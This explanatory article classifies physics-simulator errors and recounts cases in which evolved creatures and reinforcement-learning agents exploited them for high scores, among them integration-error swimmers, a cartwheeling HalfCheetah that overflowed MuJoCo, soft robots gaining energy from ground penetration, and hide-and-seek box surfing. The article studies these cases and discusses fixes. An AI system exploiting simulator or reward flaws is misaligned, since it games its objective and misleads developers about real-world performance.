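# Kinds of Physics-Simulator Error That Optimizing Agents Exploit

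## What is a physics simulator, and where can its errors lie?

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that computes how objects move by updating their positions and velocities in small time steps. Engineers use simulators to test designs before building them, and robotics laboratories use them to train the software that controls robots' legs and arms, since a simulated robot costs little and cannot hurt anyone. Every simulator has errors, but they usually do little harm until someone couples the simulator to an optimizer, which is any search that changes a design or controller to raise a score. Optimizers include evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training on a reward signal) and searches in which a language model proposes the candidates. They have repeatedly found exploits, which are behaviours or designs whose high scores depend on the simulator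 being wrong. What an exploit looks like and what will stop it depend on the kind of error.

### One pass through the loop

At any moment the simulator holds a state, which for a single body is its position, orientation and velocity, and for a robot includes the angles and speeds of its joints. Each pass through the loop begins with the forces. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation chapter on the mathematics of a simulator common in robotics research, relates them to motion by a version of Newton's second law:

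M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

M is the inertia of the jointed bodies and a is their acceleration. The term c combines gravity and the effects of rotation, τ is the force from motors, springs and anything the user adds, and Jᵀ f is the force from contacts and other constraints. Most of these terms can be computed directly from the state and the motor commands, but the contact force f cannot, because how hard the floor pushes on a foot depends on everything else pushing on the foot.

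An integrator, the rule that computes the next state from the present state and the forces, then turns acceleration into motion. The usual choice is semi-implicit Euler. If h is the time step, the interval of simulated time between two computed states, the rule reads:

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration  
new position = old position + h × new velocity

DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, a guide for users of another robotics engine, gives the order of work within a step: compute accelerations, update velocities, correct the velocities for contacts, and then move the bodies. In the contact correction, collision detection finds the bodies that touch or overlap, and the contact solver computes the pushes and friction between them. The simulator then advances time by h and repeats the loop from the new state.

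This procedure can skip the moment of contact between two bodies. Suppose a ball is dropped with its lowest point 4.9 metres above the floor, gravity is 9.8 m/s², and the time step is 0.01 seconds. By Newton's laws, the ball touches the floor after exactly one second. In the simulator, it is 4.9 centimetres above the floor after 99 steps. Step 100 moves it 9.8 centimetres, leaving it 4.9 centimetres inside the floor, so no computed state has the ball just touching the floor. The contact solver has to start from a penetration, an overlap between two solid bodies, and apply a push that a real floor would have begun to apply earlier.

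A trial is one run of the loop, from a starting state to a final score. An optimizer runs many trials, varying the candidates and keeping those that score well. Current simulators can do this quickly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes engines that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

The practice is much older than that hardware. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims used simulated evolution to breed creatures made of rigid blocks, shaping both their bodies and the networks that controlled them, so that they could swim, walk, jump and follow a light. A typical population held 300 creatures, and each had a trial of perhaps ten simulated seconds. The best fifth survived, and their mutated and recombined offspring replaced the rest. Over 50 to 100 generations, that comes to between ten and thirty thousand trials. Sims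 warned that any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and even round-off error, would "inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He was probably writing from experience, since *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that some of his swimmers gained speed from integration error and some of his jumpers took off because of a fault in the collision code. Sims also noted that evolution can be used to debug a simulator, though he considered it a lazy method and not the most practical.

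### From the world to a number

In *Uncertainty and error in computational simulations*, the engineer William Oberkampf divides a simulation into six phases: conceptual modeling of the physical system, mathematical modeling, discretization, programming, numerical solution, and interpretation of the results. Simulating the falling ball involves all six, and error can enter in any of them.

The builder of a simulator first decides which physics to include. The equations for the ball leave out the air and treat the floor as perfectly rigid. A robot model leaves out much more. Aljalbout and colleagues list links that bend under load, joints with play in them, and batteries whose voltage sags when the motors draw a lot of current, so that the real motor delivers less torque than the simulated one. Simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in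 Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). These are model omissions, which are real limits or effects that the equations leave out. Faster computers do not remove them, because even an exact solution of the equations would have them.

Discretization replaces continuous equations with finite time steps, grids or sample points. The ball's extra 4.9 centimetres of fall is discretization error, which shrinks as the time step gets smaller. Halving the step to h = 0.005 leaves the ball 2.45 centimetres too low at the end of the second, but doubles the number of steps.

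The program can also contain implementation bugs, where the code fails to compute what its equations or algorithm specify. For example, if the code reversed the sign of the contact force, the force would pull the ball further into the floor, even if the equations on paper were correct.

Running the simulator also introduces errors. Most contact solvers improve a guess repeatedly, and MuJoCo's documentation notes that its solver usually stops before fully converging. To check the resulting error, the engine can calculate the forces implied by its computed accelerations and record how much they differ from the forces in the original calculation. Arithmetic adds a smaller error. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of binary digits, and 0.01 has no exact binary form, so a hundred time steps of 0.01 seconds do not add up to exactly one second. The discrepancy is less than one part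 in a trillion, which is negligible for a falling ball.

Roboticists accept much of this error on purpose. *CENIC* (2025), a proposal for more accurate contact simulation, points out that most robotics simulators take their time-stepping methods from computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. More careful engineering tools vary the time step to keep numerical error below a chosen limit, so any disagreement with reality beyond that limit must come from the equations. These tools are mostly too slow for training robots, which requires simulation at real-time speed or well above it.

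For understanding exploits, the phases reduce to four classes of error.

| Class | Where it enters | What goes wrong | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | The rule that advances the state | Small errors in velocity or position build up from step to step | Speed or height from no source |
| Contact | Collision detection and the contact solver | Bodies overlap, and the push between them is late, too strong or in the wrong direction | A launch, or a grip that should slip |
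| Discretization and floating point | Finite steps, grids, sample points and digits | Events between computed points go unseen; numbers round off or overflow | Passage through an obstacle, or a force that vanishes |
| Unmodelled energy or force | The choice of equations | The equations omit a limit, a cost or a loss | Motion that no machine could produce |

The time step appears in two of these rows. Integration errors are small errors in the motion that the simulator computes. The third class covers what happens between two steps or two grid points, where the simulator computes nothing, and the digits lost to rounding. The ball example includes both classes, because the ball falls too far and the simulator never computes the moment it touches the floor. The contact solver then has to handle the result. An implementation bug can produce an error of any class.

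Spurious energy, which appears in a simulation without any modelled source, is often a symptom of the first three classes of error. An integrator can add a little energy at every step. A contact solver can add a lot at once by pushing overlapping bodies apart too hard, and rounding or overflow can corrupt a force that would otherwise have balanced. A simulated creature that swims impossibly fast is therefore good evidence of spurious energy, but it does little to show which kind of error produced it.

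In the fourth class, the equations themselves allow behaviour that is impossible for a real machine, so even a perfect integrator and a perfect contact solver would reproduce the exploit. For example, a damper should resist motion. MuJoCo lets the user set the damping force on a joint moving at speed v to −(av + bv|v| + cv³), and leaves it to the user to choose coefficients that keep the force opposed to the motion. If a = 1, b = −3 and c = 1, the damper pushes a joint sliding at 1 metre per second in its direction of motion with a force of 1 newton, adding energy at a rate of 1 watt.

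A better-known case involves reinforcement-learning agents that played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2020 collection, describes how the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the environment let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground. Energy can still balance in such a world, since the agent's actuator supplies the work, but the agent has nothing to push against.

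Simulator errors can also lower a controller's score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents an engine throwing objects out of place after a robot had put them down correctly, and the benchmark counting this as the robot's failure. A search discards candidates that lose points to such errors and keeps those that gain points from other errors.

### Wrong physics and wrong scores

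Interpretation, the last of Oberkampf's phases, can fail even when every earlier phase has worked. Sims first scored walking creatures by their average speed over the ground during the ten seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, including some that somersaulted to carry the motion further. These falls were consistent with the simulated physics. A real block dropped two metres also reaches 6.3 metres per second, and the creatures started with the energy stored in their height. Sims fixed the problem without changing the laws of motion. Before scoring began, the simulator ran each creature without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass had stopped sinking, which used up the stored energy.

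Peter Krcah, working later with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump and had the same trouble twice. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Selecting for this produced real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that cleared about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and scores rose nearly tenfold. The new creatures were long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. They too obeyed the simulated physics, and a more accurate engine would have given them much the same score.

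One test for telling the two kinds of failure apart is therefore whether the behaviour would keep its score in a perfect simulator. Swimmers that rely on integration error would lose theirs, so they count as exploits in the sense used here. Falling towers do not count, because they would still score well.

The two collections draw a similar line in a slightly different place. Lehman and colleagues class the towers and the somersaulting poles as cases of misspecified fitness functions, and the twitching swimmers as "unintended debugging". They also class as misspecified fitness a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon that placed all the atoms on a single point. That makes sense because the physicists' energy formula supplied the score, but the error belongs to the fourth class because the formula allowed an arrangement that is impossible for real matter. Dharna and colleagues separate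 gaming an objective from exploiting weaknesses in the environment. Their second group includes a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips after the researchers removed a rule ending the trial when it fell. Removing that rule changed what the robot was free to do but not the physics.

Neither collection shows how common exploits are, because the editors wanted surprising anecdotes. The first collection contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, and the second contains 26. The collections are useful for the mechanisms they describe, many of which were reported by the people who ran the experiments.

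### When a search chooses the motion

Simulators are used for prediction, but some researchers also want to use models of the world to prove that systems are safe. The premise of such a proof is a formal world model, a mathematically precise description of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) combines this model with a safety specification, which states the property the system must have, and a verifier, which produces the guarantee that the system has it. The guarantee holds with respect to the world model, so if the model wrongly rules out falling, a correct proof can certify a robot that falls. A simulator usually returns a single next state, whereas a formal world model may return a set of them, and the paper proposes that the model err on the side of including too much wherever feasible. Models can also be learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn,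 Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn models that both predict well and can be formally analyzed.

Good prediction, however, is nearly always an average. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap between simulated and real dynamics as

G = E₍s,a₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

where T gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, D measures how far the simulator's prediction lies from reality, and E averages over states and actions drawn from the real environment. Suppose a simulator is badly wrong in one state out of a million. The average hardly moves. A controller that steers into that state and stays there has a score made entirely of error, and if the error is favourable, an optimizer will prefer that controller to every honest competitor it has tried.

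Aerospace engineers encountered a milder form of this problem long ago. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, written for users of airflow simulations, defines "prediction" as using a model under conditions for which nobody has validated it, and states that validation cannot formally estimate the accuracy of the result. An engineer can choose to stay close to the validated cases, but an optimizer does so only if its score or constraints keep it there. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) likewise holds that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe.

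*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural-network simulators trained on recordings of a walking four-legged robot. Their errors came from missing data, whereas a hand-written engine's errors come from its equations and methods. The networks predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Controllers trained inside the networks strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data than the original authors' controller did. The networks predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes, but the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes run outside the learned model.

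## How does numerical integration create energy from nothing?

The clearest recorded case is the swimmers that Sims evolved in simulated water. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, his simulator first used "a simple Euler method" to advance their motion. This worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them "free energy" and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The system Sims published in 1994 instead uses a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which estimates the integration error and adjusts the time step to control it.

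Lehman and colleagues give no speeds or twitching rates, but the arithmetic of Euler's method still shows why fast movements and small parts should be advantageous, and why ordinary swimming looked realistic.

### Why a fast twitch pays

The simplest version, explicit Euler, computes both updates from the old state:

new position = old position + h × old velocity  
new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

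Semi-implicit Euler differs from explicit Euler only in using the new velocity to move the body. Lehman and colleagues do not specify which version Sims used, but "simple Euler" normally means the explicit one.

Consider a limb that swings like a weight on a spring. Its acceleration is −ω²x, where x is its distance from the middle of the swing and ω is its angular frequency (2π times the number of swings per second). Its energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². On a graph with ωx along one axis and v along the other, the true motion runs round a circle, and the square of the radius measures the energy. Explicit Euler leaves the circle along a tangent, for a distance of hω times the radius. The end of a tangent always lies outside the circle, and by Pythagoras's theorem

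energy after the step = (1 + h²ω²) × energy before the step

The factor exceeds 1 at every point of the swing, so no later step removes the added energy. With h = 0.01 seconds, a limb swinging five times a second has ω = 31.4 radians per second and gains 9.9 per cent per step. After 100 steps, or one simulated second, its energy has grown by a factor of about 12,000. A limb that swings once every two seconds gains 0.1 per cent per step, or a factor of about 1.10 over the same second. Growth over one second is roughly e raised to the power hω², so multiplying the frequency by ten multiplies the exponent by a hundred.

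Mass affects the exponent through ω. For a spring of stiffness k pulling on a part of mass m, ω² = k/m, so a part with a tenth of the mass has ten times the exponent. Sims's search could change bodies as well as movements, so it could find small parts and fast twitches together. The free swing is a simplification, since muscles drove the limbs, but the derivation still applies where the force on a limb depends on its position, as with a spring at the end of a joint's range or a muscle that responds to a joint-angle sensor.

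Drag from the water also removes energy, which probably explains why the fault stayed hidden in slow swimmers. Suppose drag is strong enough that a real limb would keep 37 per cent of its energy after one second. Explicit Euler then multiplies the energy at each step by about 1 − 0.01 + h²ω². After one second, the slow limb has 40 per cent of its initial energy, an error too small to see by watching, while the fast limb has about 4,900 times its initial energy. If drag increases with speed, the growth eventually stops when the water removes energy as fast as the integrator adds it. The limb can then keep pushing against the water with energy that comes from the integrator instead of its muscles.

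### Smaller steps and better rules

Shortening the time step slows the energy growth, but explicit Euler needs very short steps to keep it small. At h = 0.001 seconds, the fast limb's energy still grows 2.7-fold in a second. Limiting the growth to 1 per cent a second takes a step of about 0.00001 seconds, a thousand times shorter than the original. The ten to thirty thousand ten-second trials in one of Sims's runs would then take 10 to 30 billion steps instead of 10 to 30 million.

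Changing the integration rule takes much less computation. The table gives the energy of the same two limbs, without drag, after one second at h = 0.01.

| Integrator | Five swings a second | One swing in two seconds | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Multiplied by 12,000 | Multiplied by 1.10 | Never, for an undamped swing |
| Implicit Euler | Divided by 12,000 | Divided by 1.10 | Always |
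| Semi-implicit Euler | Rises and falls, with peaks up to 1.37 times the troughs | Rises and falls by about 3 per cent | hω is below 2 |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | Falls by 0.13 per cent | Falls by about a billionth | hω is below 2.83 |

Implicit Euler uses the acceleration at the end of the step, which the program must find by solving an equation. This method would have denied the twitching swimmers the energy they gained from integration error. But it also removes energy that a real machine would keep, which helps any controller that has to make something stop moving. For example, an optimizer scored on how quickly a robot arm stops shaking would get damping that no real arm has.

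Semi-implicit Euler takes almost no extra computation. According to the documentation of featherstone, a software library for simulating jointed bodies, energy oscillates within bounds under semi-implicit Euler but drifts upward under explicit Euler. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler, and its documentation calls the semi-implicit version "strictly better". DART also uses the semi-implicit version. The simplest form of the swimmers' trick therefore no longer works in these engines.

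The semi-implicit rule does have a stability limit, at hω = 2, and it fails abruptly beyond it. At hω = 2.1, energy grows about 3.5-fold at every step. With h = 0.01 seconds, the limit corresponds to about 32 swings a second. It applies to the fastest vibration anywhere in the model, which can be much faster than a robot's walking motion. For example, a 0.1-kilogram foot on a spring of 4,000 newtons per metre is exactly at this limit.

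Engineers call such a model stiff. Some part of it could vibrate far faster than the motion they care about, and stability, rather than accuracy, limits the time step. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for a biomechanics simulator, lists both explicit and semi-implicit Euler as unstable for stiff systems. DART's guide warns that large steps risk instability with stiff springs, damping or high-gain controllers. The controllers matter most because the optimizer often chooses them. A servo that pulls a joint toward a target angle acts as a spring, and raising its gain stiffens the spring. An optimizer that can raise gains or lighten limbs can therefore make a model unstable even if its builder chose a time step that was stable for the original design.

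Fourth-order Runge-Kutta evaluates the forces four times per step and combines the results. According to MuJoCo's documentation, it does better on energy-conserving systems than the single-step methods, even when those take steps a quarter as long and so use the same amount of computation. MuJoCo's developers note the drawback that the program has to run the controller, as well as the physics, several times per step. An implicit method can be significantly more stable when large forces depend on velocity, as with strong damping.

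### What an error estimate misses

Local error is the error an integrator makes in one step from a correct state, and global error is the error accumulated by the end of the run. With step size h, explicit Euler's local error shrinks as h², but smaller steps also mean more steps, so its global error shrinks only as h. For fourth-order Runge-Kutta, local error shrinks as h⁵ and global error as h⁴.

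The higher power makes a large difference in practice. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) measured the energy drift of Acrobot, a standard task in which a controller swings up a two-link pendulum. Acrobot uses fourth-order Runge-Kutta with a step of 0.2 seconds, which gave a relative energy drift of 0.00355. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the drift fell to 0.000000015, about 230,000 times less for twenty times the steps. At the original step, the drift violated energy conservation more than a 30 per cent error in one of the pendulum's parameters did. A good integrator with a coarse step can therefore hide quite a large modelling mistake from anyone who checks the energy.

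Adaptive methods adjust the time step during the run. Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg computes each step at two orders of accuracy from largely the same force evaluations and uses the difference to estimate the local error. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance, the program rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Sims's published simulator typically took between one and five steps for each thirtieth of a second. Adaptive stepping removes most of the reward for twitching, because a fast movement forces the simulator to take the short steps needed to compute it accurately.

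Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and one that suits ordinary motion can miss the error in a small, fast twitch. In the example of the same two limbs, simulated with explicit Euler at h = 0.01, the slow limb swings 10 centimetres to either side and the fast one 1 millimetre. The largest local error in position is ½h²ω² times the size of the swing, or 0.05 millimetres for both. A tolerance of 0.1 millimetres therefore accepts both, although the slow limb gains 0.1 per cent of its energy per step and the fast one 9.9 per cent. The test detects the fast limb's error if its swing grows past 2 millimetres, but drag may keep the swing smaller than that. Measuring error relative to the size of the swing, or testing velocity as well, makes the test more sensitive to errors in small, fast swings.

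Adaptive steps make the running time unpredictable. A trial with many stiff contacts or fast vibrations may need many times as many steps as one without them, and a simulator that runs thousands of robots in lockstep would have to wait for the slowest. A minimum step size limits the running time, but the integrator then no longer meets the error tolerance for motions that need smaller steps.

### Exploding creatures

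*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using MathEngine, a commercial physics engine, usually with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. They had tried to limit the forces on the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for that step. Errors accumulated until the contact and joint solver failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

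A shorter step would have made the simulation more stable, but a typical run already took four to eight hours. Taylor and Massey instead counted the engine's warnings and aborted any creature that passed a set number. They also checked for excessive speeds and threw out any creature that had already exploded. They had seen weaknesses in several engines and expected to need such checks with any engine then available. The checks stop catastrophic failures, but a creature that gains a modest amount of energy without triggering many warnings would keep its score. A search that penalises only explosions therefore favours such creatures.

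### The cartwheeling cheetah

Two decades later, a learned controller pushed MuJoCo to a similar failure. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) describe it in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, though they were not looking for simulator faults. They were testing whether automatic tuning could beat hand tuning for PETS, an algorithm that trains neural networks to predict how a simulated robot will move and then plans actions using the predictions. The settings to be tuned included the learning rate and how far ahead PETS plans. One of the test tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane is rewarded for forward speed.

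Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead of running. The five best members of one population reached returns of around 50,000, whereas ordinary running gaits in the same study scored around 10,000. A trial has 1,000 steps and the reward at each is essentially the forward speed, so these returns mean average speeds of roughly 50 and 10 metres per second. Some of the cheetahs moved so fast that the simulation failed with a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the same work, reproduces the engine's warning of a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in the accelerations, logged 40.42 seconds into a trial.

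The tuning method affected whether a population discovered the cartwheel. One variant returned an agent to an earlier checkpoint when its performance dropped sharply. When this variant tuned the planner's settings, it produced agents that ran reliably but none that cartwheeled, because agents discovered the cartwheel by stumbling and the variant kept resetting those that stumbled.

It is hard to say how much of the 50,000 came from integration error. Zhang and colleagues call the fault a bug that lets forward speed rise to infinity, and the final breakdown is clearly numerical. But the cheetah's motors do supply energy, and a cartwheel is not impossible, so part of the gain may be legitimate within the model. The top speeds are suspect because a body rolling at 50 metres per second on a radius of half a metre turns at 100 radians per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it would turn 57 degrees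 between one computed state and the next. A better test than replaying the recorded actions would be to run the controller again with a much shorter step and see whether it still reached the same speeds. Replay alone would not settle the matter, because small differences grow quickly in such a motion.

### What has changed in MuJoCo

MuJoCo has since gained better integrators. Its release notes, which PyUp reproduces, introduced "implicitfast" and recommended it for all new models. It treats most velocity-dependent forces implicitly and takes about as much computation as Euler, which the current documentation recommends only for compatibility with older models. But old benchmarks tend to keep their old physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven reinforcement-learning environments and found no evidence that the dynamics had changed in any of them.

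HalfCheetah is still in use. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) runs it with semi-implicit Euler and steps of 0.025 seconds, but changes the score to subtract three times the square of the body's pitch angle in radians. Being upside down then lowers the score by about as much as 30 metres per second of forward speed raises it. This makes cartwheels much less rewarding but doesn't change the integrator.

When an object with unequal proportions tumbles, gyroscopic forces continually redirect its rotation. According to MuJoCo's documentation, integrating these forces explicitly can also make a fast-spinning body gain energy until the simulation diverges. In one of its example models, an ellipsoid rolls down a slope, and the simulation diverges quickly with the Euler integrator but not with implicitfast. Some simulators leave gyroscopic forces out, which removes this instability but makes the equations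 wrong. appliedAI's *Simulation in robotics*, a summary of a review paper, cites this omission as an example of a deviation that a reinforcement-learning agent can quickly discover and exploit.

MuJoCo's fix covers free bodies with nothing jointed to them, whose kinetic energy no longer rises unless something applies a force. Jointed bodies remain difficult. Another example model, a complicated pendulum, diverges quickly under the Euler and implicitfast integrators, loses energy under the fully implicit integrator, and conserves it well only under Runge-Kutta. These demonstrations come from the engine's developers rather than from trained agents, but a search over jointed designs could reach the same conditions.

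In September 2026 MuJoCo's developers added an integrator called "discrete", still under active development, which removes the stability limit for stiff springs and servos. It adds inertia, in effect replacing a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with m + h²k, where h is the time step. For the 0.1-kilogram foot at h = 0.01 seconds, a spring of 4,000 newtons per metre adds 0.4 kilograms. A spring of 100,000 newtons per metre adds 10 kilograms, so the foot stays stable but responds to a push as if it were about a hundred times heavier. A user who wants the foot to move correctly must still shorten the step.

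## What can an agent do between two time steps?

A simulator can compute every state accurately and still miss what happens between two of them. Many engines check for collisions only at the computed states. If a body is on one side of a wall at one time step and on the other side at the next, the engine finds no overlap and applies no force, an error engineers call tunnelling.

With a time step of 4 milliseconds, a body moving at 25 metres per second covers 10 centimetres per step. A small body going faster than that can cross a 10-centimetre wall without being inside it at any step. Whether it gets through depends on where the steps fall. At 30 metres per second it moves 12 centimetres per step, so from a random starting point it lands inside the wall five times out of six. At 50 metres per second it lands inside half the time. An optimizer can beat these odds if the simulator gives the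 same result for the same start, because it needs to find only one launch speed that gets through and can then use it in every trial.

Thin walls are much easier to cross. A 1-centimetre wall can fail to stop a small body moving at 2.5 metres per second. Larger bodies need more speed, because the engine can detect them until their trailing edge has left the wall. A ball 5 centimetres across would have to exceed 37.5 metres per second to cross the 10-centimetre wall undetected.

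### Testing the whole path

Continuous collision detection tests the path that a body sweeps out during a step, as well as its position at the end. *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection* (Wang, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual calculation for objects with surfaces made of triangles. The calculation assumes that every corner moves in a straight line during the step. Two triangles can then first touch only where a corner meets a face or an edge meets an edge. Either way, the four corners involved must lie in one plane at the moment of contact, which gives a cubic equation in time. The program solves the equation and checks whether the triangles touch at that moment or only line up.

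Wang and colleagues tested existing methods on about 60 million of these queries, nearly all taken from simulations, and compared the results with exact answers from algebra software. Most methods missed some collisions because of rounding error. A popular cubic solver missed 7,501 collisions in the simulation queries, or about one per 8,000 queries. Another fast method missed none of those but reported about 178,000 collisions that never happened. Wang and colleagues' own method missed no collisions and reported 19 false ones, but it took roughly three times as long as the fastest inaccurate method.

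*Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection* (2021) calls a method "conservative" if it never misses a collision, even if it sometimes raises false alarms. An animator may not mind one miss in 8,000 queries, but if passing through a wall raises the score, an optimizer will keep exactly those candidates for which the detector misses the collision. A simulator used with an optimizer therefore needs a conservative method.

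Even a conservative method can miss collisions if an object moves in a way the method doesn't account for. According to its manual, the game engine Unity ignores rotation in its sweep-based detection, so fast-spinning objects can still tunnel. If a bar spins about its centre at 100 radians per second, with its tips half a metre out, the tips travel 20 centimetres in 4 milliseconds. The centre does not move, so a straight-line sweep finds no motion to test. DigitalRune, another engine, has a slower mode that includes rotation, but it assumes that an object turns less than 180 degrees per step, which is a limit of 7,500 revolutions per minute with a 4-millisecond step.

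Unity also offers a speculative method, which enlarges the box around each body to cover its linear and angular motion and passes every possible contact to the solver. It generally needs less computation than sweeping, but it can cause "ghost collisions", in which a body reacts to a contact that should not affect it. In principle, an optimizer could exploit these too, by making a body push off a surface it isn't touching.

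Another approach is to shorten the step near a contact. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) ran 20 simulations in parallel, each with a ball hitting a plane at a different time. In each simulation, the step shrank only at that ball's own bounce. But an adaptive integrator can only adjust to forces it has sampled. If a fast body crosses a thin wall between two force evaluations, the error estimate is the same as for undisturbed flight, so the integrator does not shorten the step.

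### The vibrating soft robots

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) ran experiments in which the search could lengthen the time step. They evolved soft robots made of small cubic cells, usually in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Each position was empty or held one of four materials: two kinds of muscle, which swelled and shrank in opposite phases, and two passive tissues, one soft and one stiff. A robot's score was how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each run evolved 30 robots for 1,000 generations.

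According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Cheney, the simulator saved computation by estimating how short a time step each body needed. It assumed that bodies with more cells were less stable and gave them shorter steps. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, so they got long steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected the collision. When it did, it pushed the cells back up, adding energy that the muscles had not supplied. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

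The rule may have been reasonable for vibrations inside the body, but it didn't account for contact with the ground. How far a falling cell can sink into the ground in one step depends on its speed and the length of the step, regardless of how many other cells are attached to it, so doubling the step doubles the possible depth.

The researchers made three changes:

- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, which removes some of the added energy.
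- They raised the minimum size of a robot, which rules out the bodies with the longest steps.
- They changed the time-step calculation to reduce ground penetration.

Only the third change deals with the cause. Extra damping also takes energy from robots that bounce legitimately, and bouncing was a common gait in the published experiment. A minimum size rules out small robots that might have walked well.

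The mistake was to let a design variable, the number of cells, control the simulator's accuracy. A robot could therefore improve its score by having a cell count that made its simulation less accurate. Here the design choice caused the simulator to use a longer step, whereas the stiff servos discussed earlier made the model need a shorter one. A safer rule would give every candidate the same step, short enough for the most demanding body, or shorten the step whenever the measured penetration exceeds a limit.

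Scoring can increase the incentive to exploit such a loophole. In one version of the published experiment, Cheney and colleagues multiplied the distance travelled by 1 − n/1000, where n is the number of cells, so a robot with 400 cells kept 60 per cent of its score. Lehman and colleagues do not specify which runs produced the vibrating robots, but under the original time-step rule this penalty would have pushed evolution towards bodies with fewer cells, which had the least accurate physics.

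### Commands held between decisions

A controller usually makes decisions less often than the simulator computes states. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), for example, most of the robots have a physics step of 5 milliseconds and receive a new command every four steps, or 50 times a second. The simulator holds the joints' target positions constant between commands.

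Holding a command constant between decisions can add energy even if the physics is exact. Suppose a controller sets a motor's torque to imitate a spring, so that a joint would swing at angular frequency ω, and the motor holds each torque for T seconds. The torque lags behind the joint's motion, so the energy of an undamped swing grows by an average factor of 1 + ω²T²/2 per decision. At five swings a second and 50 decisions a second, the energy grows by about 20 per cent per decision. The motor supplies this energy, so a real robot with the same timing would gain it too. The simulator is in error if its motor responds sooner, or more often, than the real one.

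*Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) describes a robot that vibrated too much to be usable when a learned controller set its torques 200 times a second. The researchers stopped the vibration by adjusting the torques 40,000 times a second between the controller's decisions, using a linear approximation of how the controller responds to small changes in the robot's state.

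An optimizer can also choose commands that switch faster than a real motor can follow. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot and a matching MuJoCo simulation. In early experiments, learned controllers jittered the feet by switching commands rapidly between extremes. This moved the simulated robot forward and earned high rewards, but did not work on the real one. Lupu and colleagues give no scores for these controllers and blame inaccurate dynamics or contact models in general, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from simulated motors that respond too quickly.

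They addressed both possibilities. They sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts so that the robot did not slide along the floor. They also gave the motors a time constant of 0.12 seconds. If a command switches between two extremes every T seconds, a simple motor model with time constant τ covers only a fraction tanh(T/2τ) of the range between them. With τ = 0.12 seconds, that fraction is 46 per cent when the command switches every 0.12 seconds and 8 per cent when it switches every 0.02 seconds, so rapid jitter produces little movement.

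Filtering the commands has a similar effect. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) smoothed the commands to a real cart that swings up and balances a pole, to keep rapid oscillation from damaging the cart.

### Changing the rate after training

A controller can also depend on the decision rate it was trained at without exploiting any error. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, trained neural networks to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions, and used the predictions to plan. They trained one version only at the default interval of 2.5 milliseconds between decisions. A second version received the interval as an input and trained on values from 1 to 50 milliseconds. They then tested both versions at various intervals on nine tasks, repeating the first version's actions to fill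 longer intervals. The second version did better on all nine. On a tap-opening task, it still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at 50 milliseconds, though each result comes from only 30 trials. Nhu and colleagues also trained versions each at a fixed interval of 10 milliseconds or more, and tried them on three of the tasks. These versions failed at every test interval.

*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) trained controllers with irregular time intervals and tested them with regular ones. On a simulated humanoid, SAC, a standard algorithm, averaged a return of 77, and a version designed for continuous time averaged 405.

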